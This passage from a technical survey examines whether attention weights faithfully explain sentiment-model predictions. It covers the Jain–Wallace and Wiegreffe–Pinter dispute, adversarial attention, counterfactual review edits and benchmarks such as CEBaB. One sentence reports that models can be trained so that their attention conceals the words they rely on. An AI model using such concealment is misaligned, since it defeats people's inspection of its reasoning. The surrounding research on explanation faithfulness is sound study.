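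Later aspect-level work has mostly avoided the question. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-granularity Attribution Network for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*, cite the doubts about attention and build integrated gradients into their model instead. They compare the two methods with heatmaps of "The price is reasonable although the service is poor". For the price, attention gave "reasonable" 0.38 and "poor" 0.33, while integrated gradients in the second layer gave them 0.85 and 0.18. Integrated gradients separated the words more clearly, but attention also ranked the right opinion word first for both aspects. The example doesn't show which method's scores describe the model better.

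*XAI-enhanced Comparative Opinion Mining via Aspect-based Scoring and Semantic Reasoning* (2026) includes a deletion test. It compares two reviews on aspects such as taste and appearance, and measures how much performance drops when it removes the adjectives that SHAP ranks highest. It tests SHAP but not attention. Nobody seems to have published a retraining test of attention on aspect-level data.

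Such a test would need fairly little computation. In Wagner and Foster's study, LIME took 93 days of processor time, while training all the classifiers took less than nine, and attention weights are available as soon as the model runs. The choice of model would matter, though, because attention in the deep memory network without location information ranks the context words in the same order for every aspect. If it ranked the opinion words highest, its rationales for the food and the service would both contain "great" and "dreadful". This would resemble the condition in which BERT received the opinion words for all aspects and scored 87.5%, so attention could do well on the test without distinguishing the aspects. Reporting results separately for sentences with opposing opinions would reveal this.

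## Changing the attention weights while the text stays the same

Deletion and retraining both change the text, so the results partly depend on how a model handles incomplete reviews. An altered-attention test avoids this problem by keeping the text and the hidden states, replacing the attention weights, and rerunning only the last part of the network. Any change in the output then comes from the weights alone. Jain and Wallace based their case against attention on this test and on the weak correlations between attention weights and other saliency methods.

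### The argument from alternative weights

Jain and Wallace's main example is a film review that a network labeled negative, with a probability of 0.01 for positive. The network gave the most attention to "waste", in "what a waste of time", and a heatmap would suggest that this word decided the label. They then found other weights that emphasized "was" and left the output at 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006.

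"Attention is not Explanation" argues that if attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, moving the weight to very different words should change the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the new heatmap is as good an explanation as the original. In the paper's example, the original heatmap highlights "waste" and the new one highlights "was", but the two words cannot both be mainly responsible for the negative prediction. So nobody can conclude that the network predicted negative because it attended to "waste".

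We can do the same with "Great food but the service was dreadful!" in the one-hop model, where the total score for the food was 0.04 and the probability of positive was 0.51. If we give "the" a weight of 0.98 and "great" a weight of 0.02, the total is still 0.02 × 2.0 = 0.04, so the output is identical even though the new heatmap is absurd.

Such alternatives are common because a classifier turns many weights into very few numbers. The seven weights in the example must sum to one and produce a total of 0.04. These two conditions leave five weights free to vary. In a film review of 179 tokens, 177 weights would be free.

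However, weights cannot be negative, which sometimes rules out alternatives that are far from the original weights. Suppose the total is 1.5, "great" has a word score of 2.0, and no other word scores above 0.1. Then the weight on "great" must be at least (1.5 − 0.1)/(2.0 − 0.1), or 0.74. Very different weights are therefore hard to find when a prediction depends on one word, but easy to find when it is close to a tie or many words support it.

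### Shuffling and searching

Jain and Wallace measured the change in output with the total variation distance. For two sets of predicted probabilities, p and p′, it is

TVD(p, p′) = ½ Σ_c |p_c − p′_c|

With two classes, the distance is the change in the probability of either class. Swapping the weights of "great" and "dreadful" lowers the probability of positive from 0.51 to 0.35, so the distance is 0.16. In the first experiment, they shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median distance.

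The second experiment searched for the most different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. To compare two sets of weights, it used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(α, α′) = ½ Σ_i α_i ln(α_i / m_i) + ½ Σ_i α′_i ln(α′_i / m_i)

Here m_i is the average of α_i and α′_i. The divergence is 0 for identical weights and has a maximum of about 0.69, when no word has weight in both sets. It is 0.53 between the original weights for the food and the set with 0.98 on "the". The search was for several sets of weights that were far from the original and from each other but changed the output by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering.

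Jain and Wallace published most of these results as plots. With bidirectional LSTMs, shuffling the attention weights barely changed the output for many texts, even when one word had a large weight. The search often found weights that diverged from the originals by nearly the maximum amount, and a large original weight made this only slightly harder. Attention weights appeared more faithful in the models with an averaging encoder, where each vector depends on a single word.

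The clearest exception was a task of detecting diabetes in medical records. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only weights similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words reliably indicate the disease. In that case, by the arithmetic above, the weights can't change much without changing the output. For records without diabetes, very different weights were easy to find.

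A small change in probability can also correspond to a larger change in the score. In a two-class model, a probability of 0.01 corresponds to a total score of about −4.6, and 0.016 corresponds to about −4.1. The same half-point shift would move a tied prediction from 0.50 to 0.62. The median change of 0.006 in the film review therefore shows that the label was stable, but not that the weights had no effect on the score.

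### One text or two

The effect of changing attention weights varies widely between tasks. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) compared tasks with one input text and tasks with two. They shuffled the weights of trained models or made them all equal, and trained new models with equal weights from the start. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

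| Data | Original accuracy | Shuffled after training | Equal after training | Equal from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 83.4% | −1.7 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7% | −5.1 | −6.3 | −0.8 |
| News topics | 96.4% | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Yelp ratings | 66.7% | −7.8 | −6.3 | −0.5 |
| Inference between sentences (SNLI) | 75.7% | −41.0 | −42.9 | −41.8 |
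| Questions about CNN articles | 63.4% | −54.8 | −55.9 | −30.8 |

In the single-text tasks, models trained with equal attention weights were nearly as accurate as the originals. The original models still lost five to eight points on Yelp and full film reviews when their attention weights were changed after training, so they depended on weights that the task did not require.

Vashishth and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to what the weights depend on. When a task has one text, attention works as a gate that scales each hidden state up or down based on that state. When it has two, the weights for the first text also depend on the second. They conclude that attention reflects the model's reasoning only in tasks with two texts.

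That conclusion is too strong because of how the two-text models are built. The classifier receives only the weighted sum of the first text's hidden states, so the second text can affect the label only through the attention weights. Models trained with equal weights have no access to the second text, and their accuracy on SNLI is 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three labels. The weights are necessary in these models, but the word with the largest weight may not be the reason for the label.

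### An explanation or the explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject the argument from altered weights. Their first objection is that the part of the network that computes the attention weights was trained together with the rest, so an experimenter can't freely replace the weights. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from that part and searched for new ones separately for each text, without showing that any single model would produce all of these alternatives.

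The deep memory network illustrates the objection. Its tanh limits every weight in the seven-word example to about 0.55, so the network could never give "the" a weight of 0.98. A weight of 0.50 on "the" is within the limit, and the output stays the same if the other weights are 0.14 for "great", 0.07 each for "dreadful", "service" and "but", and 0.075 each for the remaining two words. But the network would have to produce these weights with the same learned numbers it uses for every other review containing "the".

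Their second objection is that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". A prediction can have several valid explanations, and finding another one does not make the first false. This is convincing for a review that contains both "great" and "superb", if either word would be enough, but less so for "waste" and "was". If almost any heatmap is compatible with the output, the reader can learn very little from a particular one about what the output depended on.

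Wiegreffe and Pinter published an early version of their argument as a blog post, and Jain and Wallace addressed some of its points when they revised their paper. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the attention module, and that several plausible explanations might exist. If there are several, they argued, the model should highlight all of them.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

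The four tests used the same kind of bidirectional LSTM as Jain and Wallace and only two-class tasks. In the first, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the model with equal weights in place of learned attention. If this does not lower performance, the model does not need attention for the task, and altering its weights is a poor way to learn about attention in models that do need it. F1 hardly fell on two news datasets (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934), so they dropped those datasets, but they kept the film-review sentences as a borderline case.

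The second test measured how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs by comparing eight models that differed only in their random seed. The weights were surprisingly stable on film-review sentences. On medical records without diabetes, they varied so much that the distant alternative weights Jain and Wallace had found there seem less remarkable.

The third test uses the LSTM's attention weights, frozen, in a simpler model that processes each word without any context. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this model too. The table gives F1 for the positive class, including results from the equal-weights test.

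| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
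| Simple model, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with the weights it learned itself, by less than one point on film-review sentences but more than five on the diabetes data. This is good evidence that learned attention is not arbitrary. It doesn't show that the LSTM relied on the same words, because the two models are different and use different word vectors.

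The last row of the table uses weights from the fourth test, which answers the objection about single texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an entire second model, the adversary, to match the first model's predictions with different attention. For each text, training minimized

TVD(p_a, p_b) − λ Σ_i α_a,i ln(α_a,i / α_b,i)

where a is the adversary, b is the original model, and λ sets how strongly training rewards different attention. With λ at 0, the second model only has to match the predictions, which makes it a useful control.

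| Data | Control: change in output | Control: JSD of attention | Adversary: change in output | Adversary: JSD of attention | Adversary: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.012 | 0.098 | 0.015 | 0.409 | 0.775 |
| Anemia | 0.008 | 0.056 | 0.017 | 0.481 | 0.942 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.032 | 0.075 | 0.036 | 0.514 | 0.823 |
| Full film reviews | 0.011 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.405 | 0.906 |

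On three of the four datasets, the adversary matched the original predictions almost as closely as the control did, although its attention was very different. On full film reviews, a stronger reward raised the divergence to 0.691, practically the maximum, and F1 was still 0.888. On the diabetes dataset, raising the divergence to 0.646 lowered F1 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but think the search over single texts greatly exaggerates how easy it is.

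One of their examples is a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances". Jain and Wallace's search put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary gave several words weights above 0.1. The original model and both alternatives gave the positive label a probability above 99.8%.

When Wiegreffe and Pinter froze the adversary's attention weights in a simple model that sees each word alone, F1 was much lower on every dataset except anemia, where the adversary's attention had changed less. They take this as a sign that the alternative weights are not equally good explanations. But the adversary has its own hidden states and may have moved information from "brilliant" to another position. A large weight on that position could then be faithful to the adversary but useless to the simple model. Experiments that Chrysostomou and Aletras review have found that developers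 can train a model so that its attention hides the words it relies on, with little loss of accuracy.

### How much each side established

The two sides asked different what-if questions. Jain and Wallace asked what one trained model would output if its attention weights were different and everything else stayed the same. Detaching the weights is the right way to test this, and they found that the output often stayed nearly the same. This is enough to reject a claim such as "the review got a negative label because the largest weight was on 'waste'".

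Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that training can often produce another model with the same predictions but different attention. This is evidence against the original heatmap only if we assume that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, which is one of the assumptions Jacovi and Goldberg list. If that assumption is false, each model's attention might be faithful to that model.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if an explanation only has to be plausible, it can still be valid when alternatives exist. They largely agree with Jain and Wallace about faithful explanations, and write that the adversarial attention weights should give pause to anyone looking for one true account of the model in its attention. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that faithfulness also has competing definitions,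 and that measures based on them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

### Hidden states that are nearly interchangeable

Both arguments lead to the same conclusion when the hidden states are almost alike. If we replace the weights α with α′, the weighted sum changes by

Σ_i (α′_i − α_i) h_i = Σ_i (α′_i − α_i)(h_i − h̄)

where h̄ is the average hidden state. The two sides are equal because both sets of weights sum to one, so whatever the hidden states have in common cancels out. If the differences from the average are tiny, even extreme changes to the weights have little effect. Jain and Wallace would find that alternatives are everywhere, and Wiegreffe and Pinter would find that equal weights work just as well. Neither result would mean that the words were unimportant, since the LSTM could have copied the evidence from "dreadful" into every position.

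When Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to produce less similar hidden states, shuffling the attention weights had more effect on the predictions, and removing the most attended states flipped the label sooner. Accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 95.4% on Yelp and from 81.8% to 80.0% on film-review sentences. The effect of shuffling therefore depends heavily on the vectors that the attention weights combine.

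The third of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests would not detect interchangeable states. An LSTM might put its largest weight on "dreadful" even if every position contained the same evidence. That weight would help a simple model that sees only single words, but it would not affect the LSTM's own prediction.

### Attempts to make the weights unique

Later theoretical work studied when attention weights can be recovered from the weighted sum they produce. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) calls the weights of an attention head identifiable if no other weights that the head could produce give the same output. Ignoring the restrictions on valid weights, the number of independent ways to change them without changing the output is the number of words minus the rank of the matrix of vectors (the number of linearly independent vectors in it). *On Identifiability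 in Transformers* shows that the weights are not unique when a text has more tokens than this rank. In BERT the rank is at most 64 for each head, so most single review sentences are short enough to avoid the problem.

In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) propose splitting the attention weights into a part that affects the weighted sum and a part that does not, and keeping only the first. Two sets of weights that give the same weighted sum then have the same "efficient attention". They conclude that this restores a unique explanation, and report that the original and adversarial weights in Wiegreffe and Pinter's setup have nearly the same efficient attention.

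The linear algebra showing that efficient attention is unique is sound, but it answers only part of the objection. An adversary just has to preserve the prediction, and many different weighted sums lead to the same prediction. For a 19-word sentence in an LSTM with 128 numbers per hidden state, usually only one set of weights produces each sum. Efficient attention is then the same as ordinary attention, but other weights can still give the same prediction.

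Naim and Asher also claim to prove that the reduced weights are never negative, which is false. If three words have the single numbers 0, 1 and 2 as their vectors and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the method changes the weights to about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. The new weights still sum to one and give the same weighted sum of 0.03, but one is negative, so they are no longer attention weights in the usual sense.

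### Verdicts since 2024

Lopardo and colleagues reviewed the debate in 2024 and judged that neither side had a solid theoretical foundation for its position. They cited later mathematical studies in which networks compensate for uninformative attention. In one, on a formal language of nested brackets, the attention pattern of a single layer could be nearly random while accuracy stayed high. They recommended LIME and gradient methods over attention weights, but noted that these methods have faults too.

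*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still uses the defense that attention is one explanation among several to justify attention scores over the sentences of a legal case. It then removes the sentences with the highest scores and checks whether the predictions change, which is stronger support than the argument.

Experiments that alter attention in transformers have given mixed results. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), replacing every head's attention with equal or average weights shifted some small transformers towards a hierarchical rule on unseen data and others towards a linear one, depending on the kinds of heads they had.

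Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, made a more targeted change to GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Four of its heads usually attend from a verb to its subject. In sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", they forced these heads to attend only to "bed" and checked whether the model now preferred "made" to "blooming". On a scale from 0 (the model treats "bed" as the subject) to 1 (it treats "flower" as the subject), the average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the attention had some influence, but the model still favored the true subject. By this measure, the effect was not significantly larger than that of changing four random heads. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the same information may be available elsewhere in the network.

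Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in four language models. Attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but this had no effect on two models. A third seemed to get slightly worse, and the effects on the fourth roughly canceled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through what their hidden states contain, not through how much attention they receive. However, they confirmed the increase in attention only at short distances, whereas the effects they failed to find were at longer ones. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that inspecting attention without intervening cannot establish what caused an output.

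### What to expect from aspect-level models

None of these experiments used an aspect-level model, but changing the attention weights in one such model, the deep memory network, should affect its predictions. The network takes a weighted sum of the embeddings of single words, which should differ from one another more than the hidden states of an LSTM do. It is also much more accurate than a model that simply averages the embeddings, which suggests that the weights matter.

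The effect of changing the attention weights is harder to predict for ATAE-LSTM. In its printed equations, the aspect cancels out of the attention formula, so the model's attention is a gate of the kind that Vashishth and colleagues describe for single texts. The aspect still reaches the classifier through the hidden states. Accuracy should therefore not fall as sharply under altered weights as it did for inference between sentences.

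Most of the separation between aspects may even happen in the hidden states. In *Explaining a Neural Attention Model for Aspect-Based Sentiment Classification Using Diagnostic Classification*, Meijer, Frasincar and Truscă (2021) trained small classifiers on the internal vectors of another aspect-level attention model. They found that the higher layers encode whether a word relates to the aspect and what sentiment it expresses towards that aspect. If ATAE-LSTM does the same, its hidden state for "dreadful" could already mark the word as irrelevant to the food, and extra attention weight on it would change little.

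Aspect-level models also allow a more informative test than shuffling, because the same sentence has a separate set of weights for each aspect. We can run the model for the food with the weights it computed for the service. In the worked example, using the published service weights (and giving "service" the weight that "food" had) lowers the probability that the food is positive from 0.51 to 0.20, so changing the weights alone is enough to reverse the label.

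If the food instead stayed clearly positive after the swap, the same heatmap would accompany a positive label for the food and a negative one for the service, so it could not explain why the labels differ. This would hold even if a single prediction can have several valid explanations, because the question is why two predictions differ. The swap also partly answers the objection that the substituted weights are arbitrary, because the model produced both sets for this sentence.

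Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests would need similar changes. Most review sentences express the same sentiment towards every aspect, so equal weights could lower overall accuracy only slightly even if attention were essential for the other sentences. The frozen-weights test would be especially useful with a simple model that isn't told the aspect. Its word vectors would be the same for the food and the service, so only the frozen weights could make its labels differ. If it labeled both aspects correctly in sentences with opposing opinions, the weights would have to contain information about which opinion belongs to which aspect.

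## Changing the review text and checking the explanation

Altering attention weights can show how much a prediction depends on them, but not what the model would predict if the customer had held a different opinion. To test that, someone creates a counterfactual review by changing the sentiment on one aspect and keeping the rest the same, then compares the model's new prediction with what readers would expect from the explanation.

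### The case for editing, and its cost

Editing a review avoids the gap left by deleting a word, which could itself change the model's prediction. "Terrible food and the service was dreadful!" is an ordinary complaint, so a changed prediction more likely reflects the changed opinion. Editing also helps with the neutral label, where there may be no opinion words to delete. An editor can add an opinion about the food to a review that had none and check whether the label changes.

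Edited reviews are expensive because people have to write them. A deletion test needs only a loop over the words, while an edit requires someone to find the opinion words, choose a replacement that fits and repair the grammar. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), who created the restaurant-review benchmark *CEBaB*, paid workers $0.25 per edit. At that rate, its 12,790 edited texts cost about $3,200, not including payment for the five people who labeled each one.

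Xing and colleagues wrote a program for their Aspect Robustness Test Set that reverses the opinions in a review. It takes the opinion words from published annotations and replaces them with antonyms of the same part of speech, or adds "not" if it finds none. It then changes "and" to "but", or "but" to "and", where the new opinions require it. Two native speakers accepted about 92% of the results as fluent and about 94% as having the intended sentiment, and annotators repaired the others by hand. In one error, the program changed a laptop's "light" weight to "dark". It also couldn't reverse opinions that depend on common sense, such as "a 2-hour wait".

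### Three edits to the running example

The program makes three kinds of edit. It reverses the sentiment of the target aspect, reverses the sentiment of the other aspects, or adds one to three new aspects whose sentiment is opposite to the target's. If another aspect already has the opposite sentiment, as the service does in the running example, the program exaggerates that sentiment instead of reversing it. The table shows what should happen when the target is the food and the model judges each aspect separately.

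| Edited review | Label for the food | Faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Terrible food and the service was dreadful! | changes to negative | "terrible" replaces "great" and supports the new label |
| Great food but the service was extremely dreadful! | stays positive | "great" is still the reason, and "extremely" adds nothing |
| Great food but the service was dreadful, and tables are uncomfortably close! | stays positive | "great" is still the reason, and the words about the tables add nothing |

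If the model mixes up the aspects, a faithful explanation has to show that. In the one-hop model from earlier, suppose "terrible" has a word score of −2.0, "and" has a score of zero and the attention weights stay the same. After the first edit, the probability that the food is positive falls from 0.51 to 0.22, so the label is correct. But "terrible" contributes −0.64 and "dreadful" contributes −0.57, so almost half of the negative contribution comes from a word about the service. An explanation that showed only "terrible" would look better, but it would be wrong because it would leave out the effect of "dreadful" on the label.

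The other two edits could easily make this model fail, because its original prediction was close to a tie. If "extremely" received 5% of the attention and the other words kept their proportions, a score below −0.76 for "extremely" would make the prediction for food negative. If the words about the tables received 20%, an average score below −0.16 would be enough. A faithful explanation would then give those words negative contributions, and a developer could see what went wrong.

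### Results on the Aspect Robustness Test Set

Xing and colleagues applied the edits to the SemEval 2014 test data, expanding the laptop set from 638 to 1,877 cases and the restaurant set from 1,120 to 3,530. They then tested nine models. The table gives the accuracy of six of them on the restaurant set before and after the edits. In the first column of results, a case counts as correct after editing only if the model gets the original review and all its edited versions right.

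| Model | All versions right | Target reversed | Others reversed | Aspects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep memory network | 75.2% → 21.5% | 80.7% → 27.5% | 84.5% → 73.7% | 75.2% → 60.7% |
| ATAE-LSTM | 76.0% → 14.6% | 83.0% → 29.0% | 86.3% → 61.3% | 76.0% → 52.3% |
| TDLSTM, no attention | 78.1% → 30.2% | 85.3% → 35.0% | 88.5% → 75.7% | 78.1% → 70.2% |
| BERT | 83.0% → 54.8% | 90.1% → 63.0% | 91.4% → 83.3% | 83.0% → 79.2% |
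| BERT, trained on more reviews | 86.7% → 59.3% | 92.2% → 72.8% | 92.6% → 81.8% | 86.7% → 80.3% |
| BERT without the aspect | 80.6% → 10.9% | 89.6% → 44.8% | 89.9% → 57.2% | 80.6% → 30.9% |

The paper's headline drop of up to 69.73 points comes from the last model, which never receives the aspect. Xing and colleagues included it to show how a model that ignores the aspect behaves. Among models that do receive the aspect, the largest drop was 63.84 points, for a convolutional network.

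The strict scoring exaggerates the failures somewhat. A model that was right 80% of the time on each of four versions, independently, would get all four right only 41% of the time. The columns for single edits avoid this problem and still show large drops for the two attention models. ATAE-LSTM lost 25 points when only the sentiment of the other aspects changed, so its label for one aspect often depended on opinions about another. For those reviews, a heatmap with all its weight on the right opinion word would be misleading.

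When the target's sentiment was reversed, both attention models did worse than the BERT model that isn't given the aspect. Negation may be part of the reason. The memory network adds up the embeddings of single words, so "not" contributes separately from the word it negates, whereas BERT can combine the two. This is a guess, because Xing and colleagues don't report separate results for antonyms and negation.

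Attention to the aspect did not make the older models robust. On laptop reviews, TDLSTM was the most robust model without BERT, and ATAE-LSTM, which uses attention, was the least robust of all nine models. TDLSTM has no attention but encodes where the aspect is in the sentence. Training on edited reviews helped much more, raising ATAE-LSTM's strict score on restaurant reviews from 14.6% to 48.7% and BERT's from 54.8% to 74.8%.

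### Why a robust prediction is not enough

The test set checks only labels, and applying the same edits to explanations would not show whether they are faithful. An explanation would pass if its highlight moved from "great" to "terrible" and left out the words about the tables. A simple rule that highlights the opinion word nearest to the aspect would usually pass too, for any model, without using anything from inside the model.

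Reviews that the model gets wrong are more informative. If the added complaint about the tables wrongly changed the model's prediction for the food to negative, a faithful method would highlight the complaint, while the nearest-word rule would still highlight "great". A test based on these edits should therefore report the model's failures separately and compare each explanation with the change in the model's output instead of with the correct answer.

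### CEBaB and the effect of an edit

CEBaB makes that comparison with edits written by people. Workers edited reviews from the booking site OpenTable to meet an assigned goal, such as making the opinion of the food negative or removing it. The four aspects are food, service, ambiance and noise, and each can be positive, negative or unknown. The dataset grew from 2,299 reviews to 15,089 texts. Five workers labeled the aspects in each text and rated it overall from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the goal.

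The models that Abraham and colleagues explain predict a review's overall rating, not the polarity of an aspect, and the explanation has to show how much an aspect matters to that rating. The benchmark therefore tests explanations given in terms of aspects, and is only indirectly a test for aspect-level models.

Let P(x) be the list of probabilities that a model gives to the five ratings for the review x, and let x′ be the edited review. The individual causal effect of the edit is

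effect(x, x′) = P(x′) − P(x)

An explanation method E sees only the original review and a description of the change, c′, such as "food becomes negative". It must predict the same list of differences. Its error is the average distance between the predicted and the actual effect over the set D of edited pairs:

error = (1/|D|) Σ Dist(P(x′) − P(x), E(x, c′))

Abraham and colleagues use three distances. The L2 distance is the length of the difference between the two lists. The cosine distance compares only their directions, and the norm difference compares only their lengths. Suppose a two-class model's probability of positive falls from 0.80 to 0.30, so the effect is (−0.50, +0.50). A predicted effect of (−0.30, +0.30) has the right direction but is too small, so its cosine distance is 0 and the other two distances are 0.28. A predicted effect of (+0.50, −0.50) has a norm difference of 0, but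 a cosine distance of 2 and an L2 distance of 1.41.

This definition distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones. When workers edited reviews to change the service from negative to positive, people's overall ratings rose by 0.98 stars on average, while BERT's predicted ratings rose by 1.42. A method that estimated a 0.98-star increase would be plausible because it matches how people rate restaurants, but it would not be faithful to BERT.

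### Scores of the explanation methods

Abraham and colleagues compared seven methods with random predictions. The table gives their errors for BERT with five ratings, where lower is better.

| Method | How it predicts the effect of a change | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | takes the difference between two random lists of probabilities | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Approximate counterfactual | runs the model on another review with the desired aspect labels | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
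| CONEXP | compares average outputs for reviews with the old and the new label | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | fits a logistic regression from aspect labels to the model's output | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| TCAV | measures the gradient along a direction that represents the aspect | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | computes Shapley values for aspects | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| CausaLM | trains a second model whose vectors lack the aspect | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
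| INLP | removes the aspect from the original model's vectors | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The approximate counterfactual was meant as a baseline, and no other method clearly beat it. S-Learner had the lowest L2 error and INLP the lowest cosine error, but both were worse at predicting the size of the effects. TCAV and ConceptSHAP were no better than random at predicting direction. Both receive less information than the best methods because neither is given the new label.

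Some of the errors are nearly the same as those of a method that always predicts no change. Abraham and colleagues also tested an LSTM with an attention layer, where CausaLM's L2 error and norm difference were both 0.76 and its cosine error was 1.00. The first two can be equal only if the predicted effects point the same way as the real ones or are close to zero. The cosine error shows that they don't point the same way, so CausaLM predicted almost no change. Its L2 error was still lower than the approximate counterfactual's (0.86) and only slightly higher than S-Learner's (0.73).

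### Methods that learn from edited reviews

Later methods cut these errors by using counterfactual reviews directly. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu et al., 2022) trains a copy of the model to imitate it. In one version, the copy receives the unedited review plus a token that stands for a change such as "food becomes negative", and learns to match the original model's output on the edited review. Once trained, the copy can predict the effect of a change without anyone writing an edit.

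In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) have a language model write the edited review, then run the model being explained on it. Their other method, which is up to 1,000 times faster, searches existing reviews for the closest match. The table shows results for BERT.

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
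| Best earlier result on each measure | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Causal proxy model, trained on sampled reviews | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Causal proxy model, trained on human edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Matching with specially trained vectors | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Edit by ChatGPT, no examples | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Edit by ChatGPT, three examples | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Edit by a small model trained on human edits | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

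The two papers explained separately trained BERT models, so small differences between their results mean little, but the improvement over the earlier methods is too large to dismiss for that reason. More data alone doesn't explain it either, because adding the human edits to S-Learner's training data lowered its L2 error only from 0.74 to 0.73.

An explanation method can score well here without identifying the words that a model used. To find out what the rating would be if the food were bad, one can rewrite the review and run the model again, much as in a deletion test. Wu and colleagues come closer to a word-level explanation with a second version of their proxy, which stores each aspect in its own part of a hidden state. They compute integrated gradients through one part at a time. In a review with loud music, friendly waiters and delicious pasta, "loud" counted most against the rating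 through the noise part, and "friendly" and "waiters" counted in its favor through the service part. "Delicious" also counted in its favor through the service part, which Wu and colleagues think may indicate a fault in the model.

All of these methods need aspect labels, but real reviews also mention aspects that nobody has labeled. Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, hid one or two of the four aspects from the methods to see how much worse the methods performed. Their own method extends S-Learner. It takes the model's hidden vectors, removes whatever the known labels can predict, and feeds the remainder to a linear model as extra, unnamed aspects.

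With two aspects hidden, MCCE's cosine error for BERT was 0.56, compared with 0.60 for a causal proxy model and 0.64 for S-Learner. Its L2 error was about the same as the proxy's (1.02 and 1.01) and lower than S-Learner's (1.29). MCCE is therefore little more accurate than the proxy, but it doesn't need edited reviews for training. The baseline errors are much higher than in the original CEBaB results, so these figures are comparable only with one another.

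### Why attention has no score on CEBaB

Attention cannot compete on CEBaB as it stands, even though one of the benchmark's own models has an attention layer. The benchmark asks how five probabilities will change if the food becomes negative. Attention answers with one non-negative number per word, and these numbers would be the same if the question were about the food becoming positive or unknown. A conversion would need at least three steps:

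1. Decide which words belong to each aspect, and add up their weights.
2. Give each sum a direction for every rating, since a weight on "great" doesn't show which ratings the word favors.
3. Turn the result into a change in probability, which depends on the new opinion as well as on the old one.

The second and third steps use information that attention weights do not contain. In a one-hop model, the natural choice is to multiply each weight by its word score, but the benchmark would then test these contributions rather than the weights alone. A researcher could also fit the direction and scale to training data, but a good score might then come from the fitted model, since S-Learner scores well without any attention weights.

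A fairer test would judge attention only on its ranking. Gat and colleagues call a method order-faithful if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a score that suits methods with arbitrary scales. For rankings over a whole dataset, it reduces each concept's effect to one number by adding up the absolute changes across classes. *LIBERTy* doesn't test attention, but attention could be scored in the same way after the first step above. If words about the food usually had more weight than words about the noise, editing what the review says about the food should usually change the rating more than editing what it says about the noise.

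*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* comes closest to a full conversion. It computes how sensitive the output is to a concept at each token, as TCAV does, and multiplies the result by the attention that token receives from the classification token. This gives a direction, but it is still a sensitivity, not a predicted change in probability. Nobody seems to have published a CEBaB score for this method or any other version of attention.

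*Using Text-Based Causal Inference to Disentangle Factors Influencing Online Review Ratings* (2026) shows how researchers still use attention when they have no measured effects to compare it with. It lists the words that get the most attention in a model designed to estimate causal effects, removes those that also rank highly in an ordinary model, and uses the remaining words as a qualitative check on the causal model. Editing the reviews would allow a quantitative check.

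### What else an edit changes

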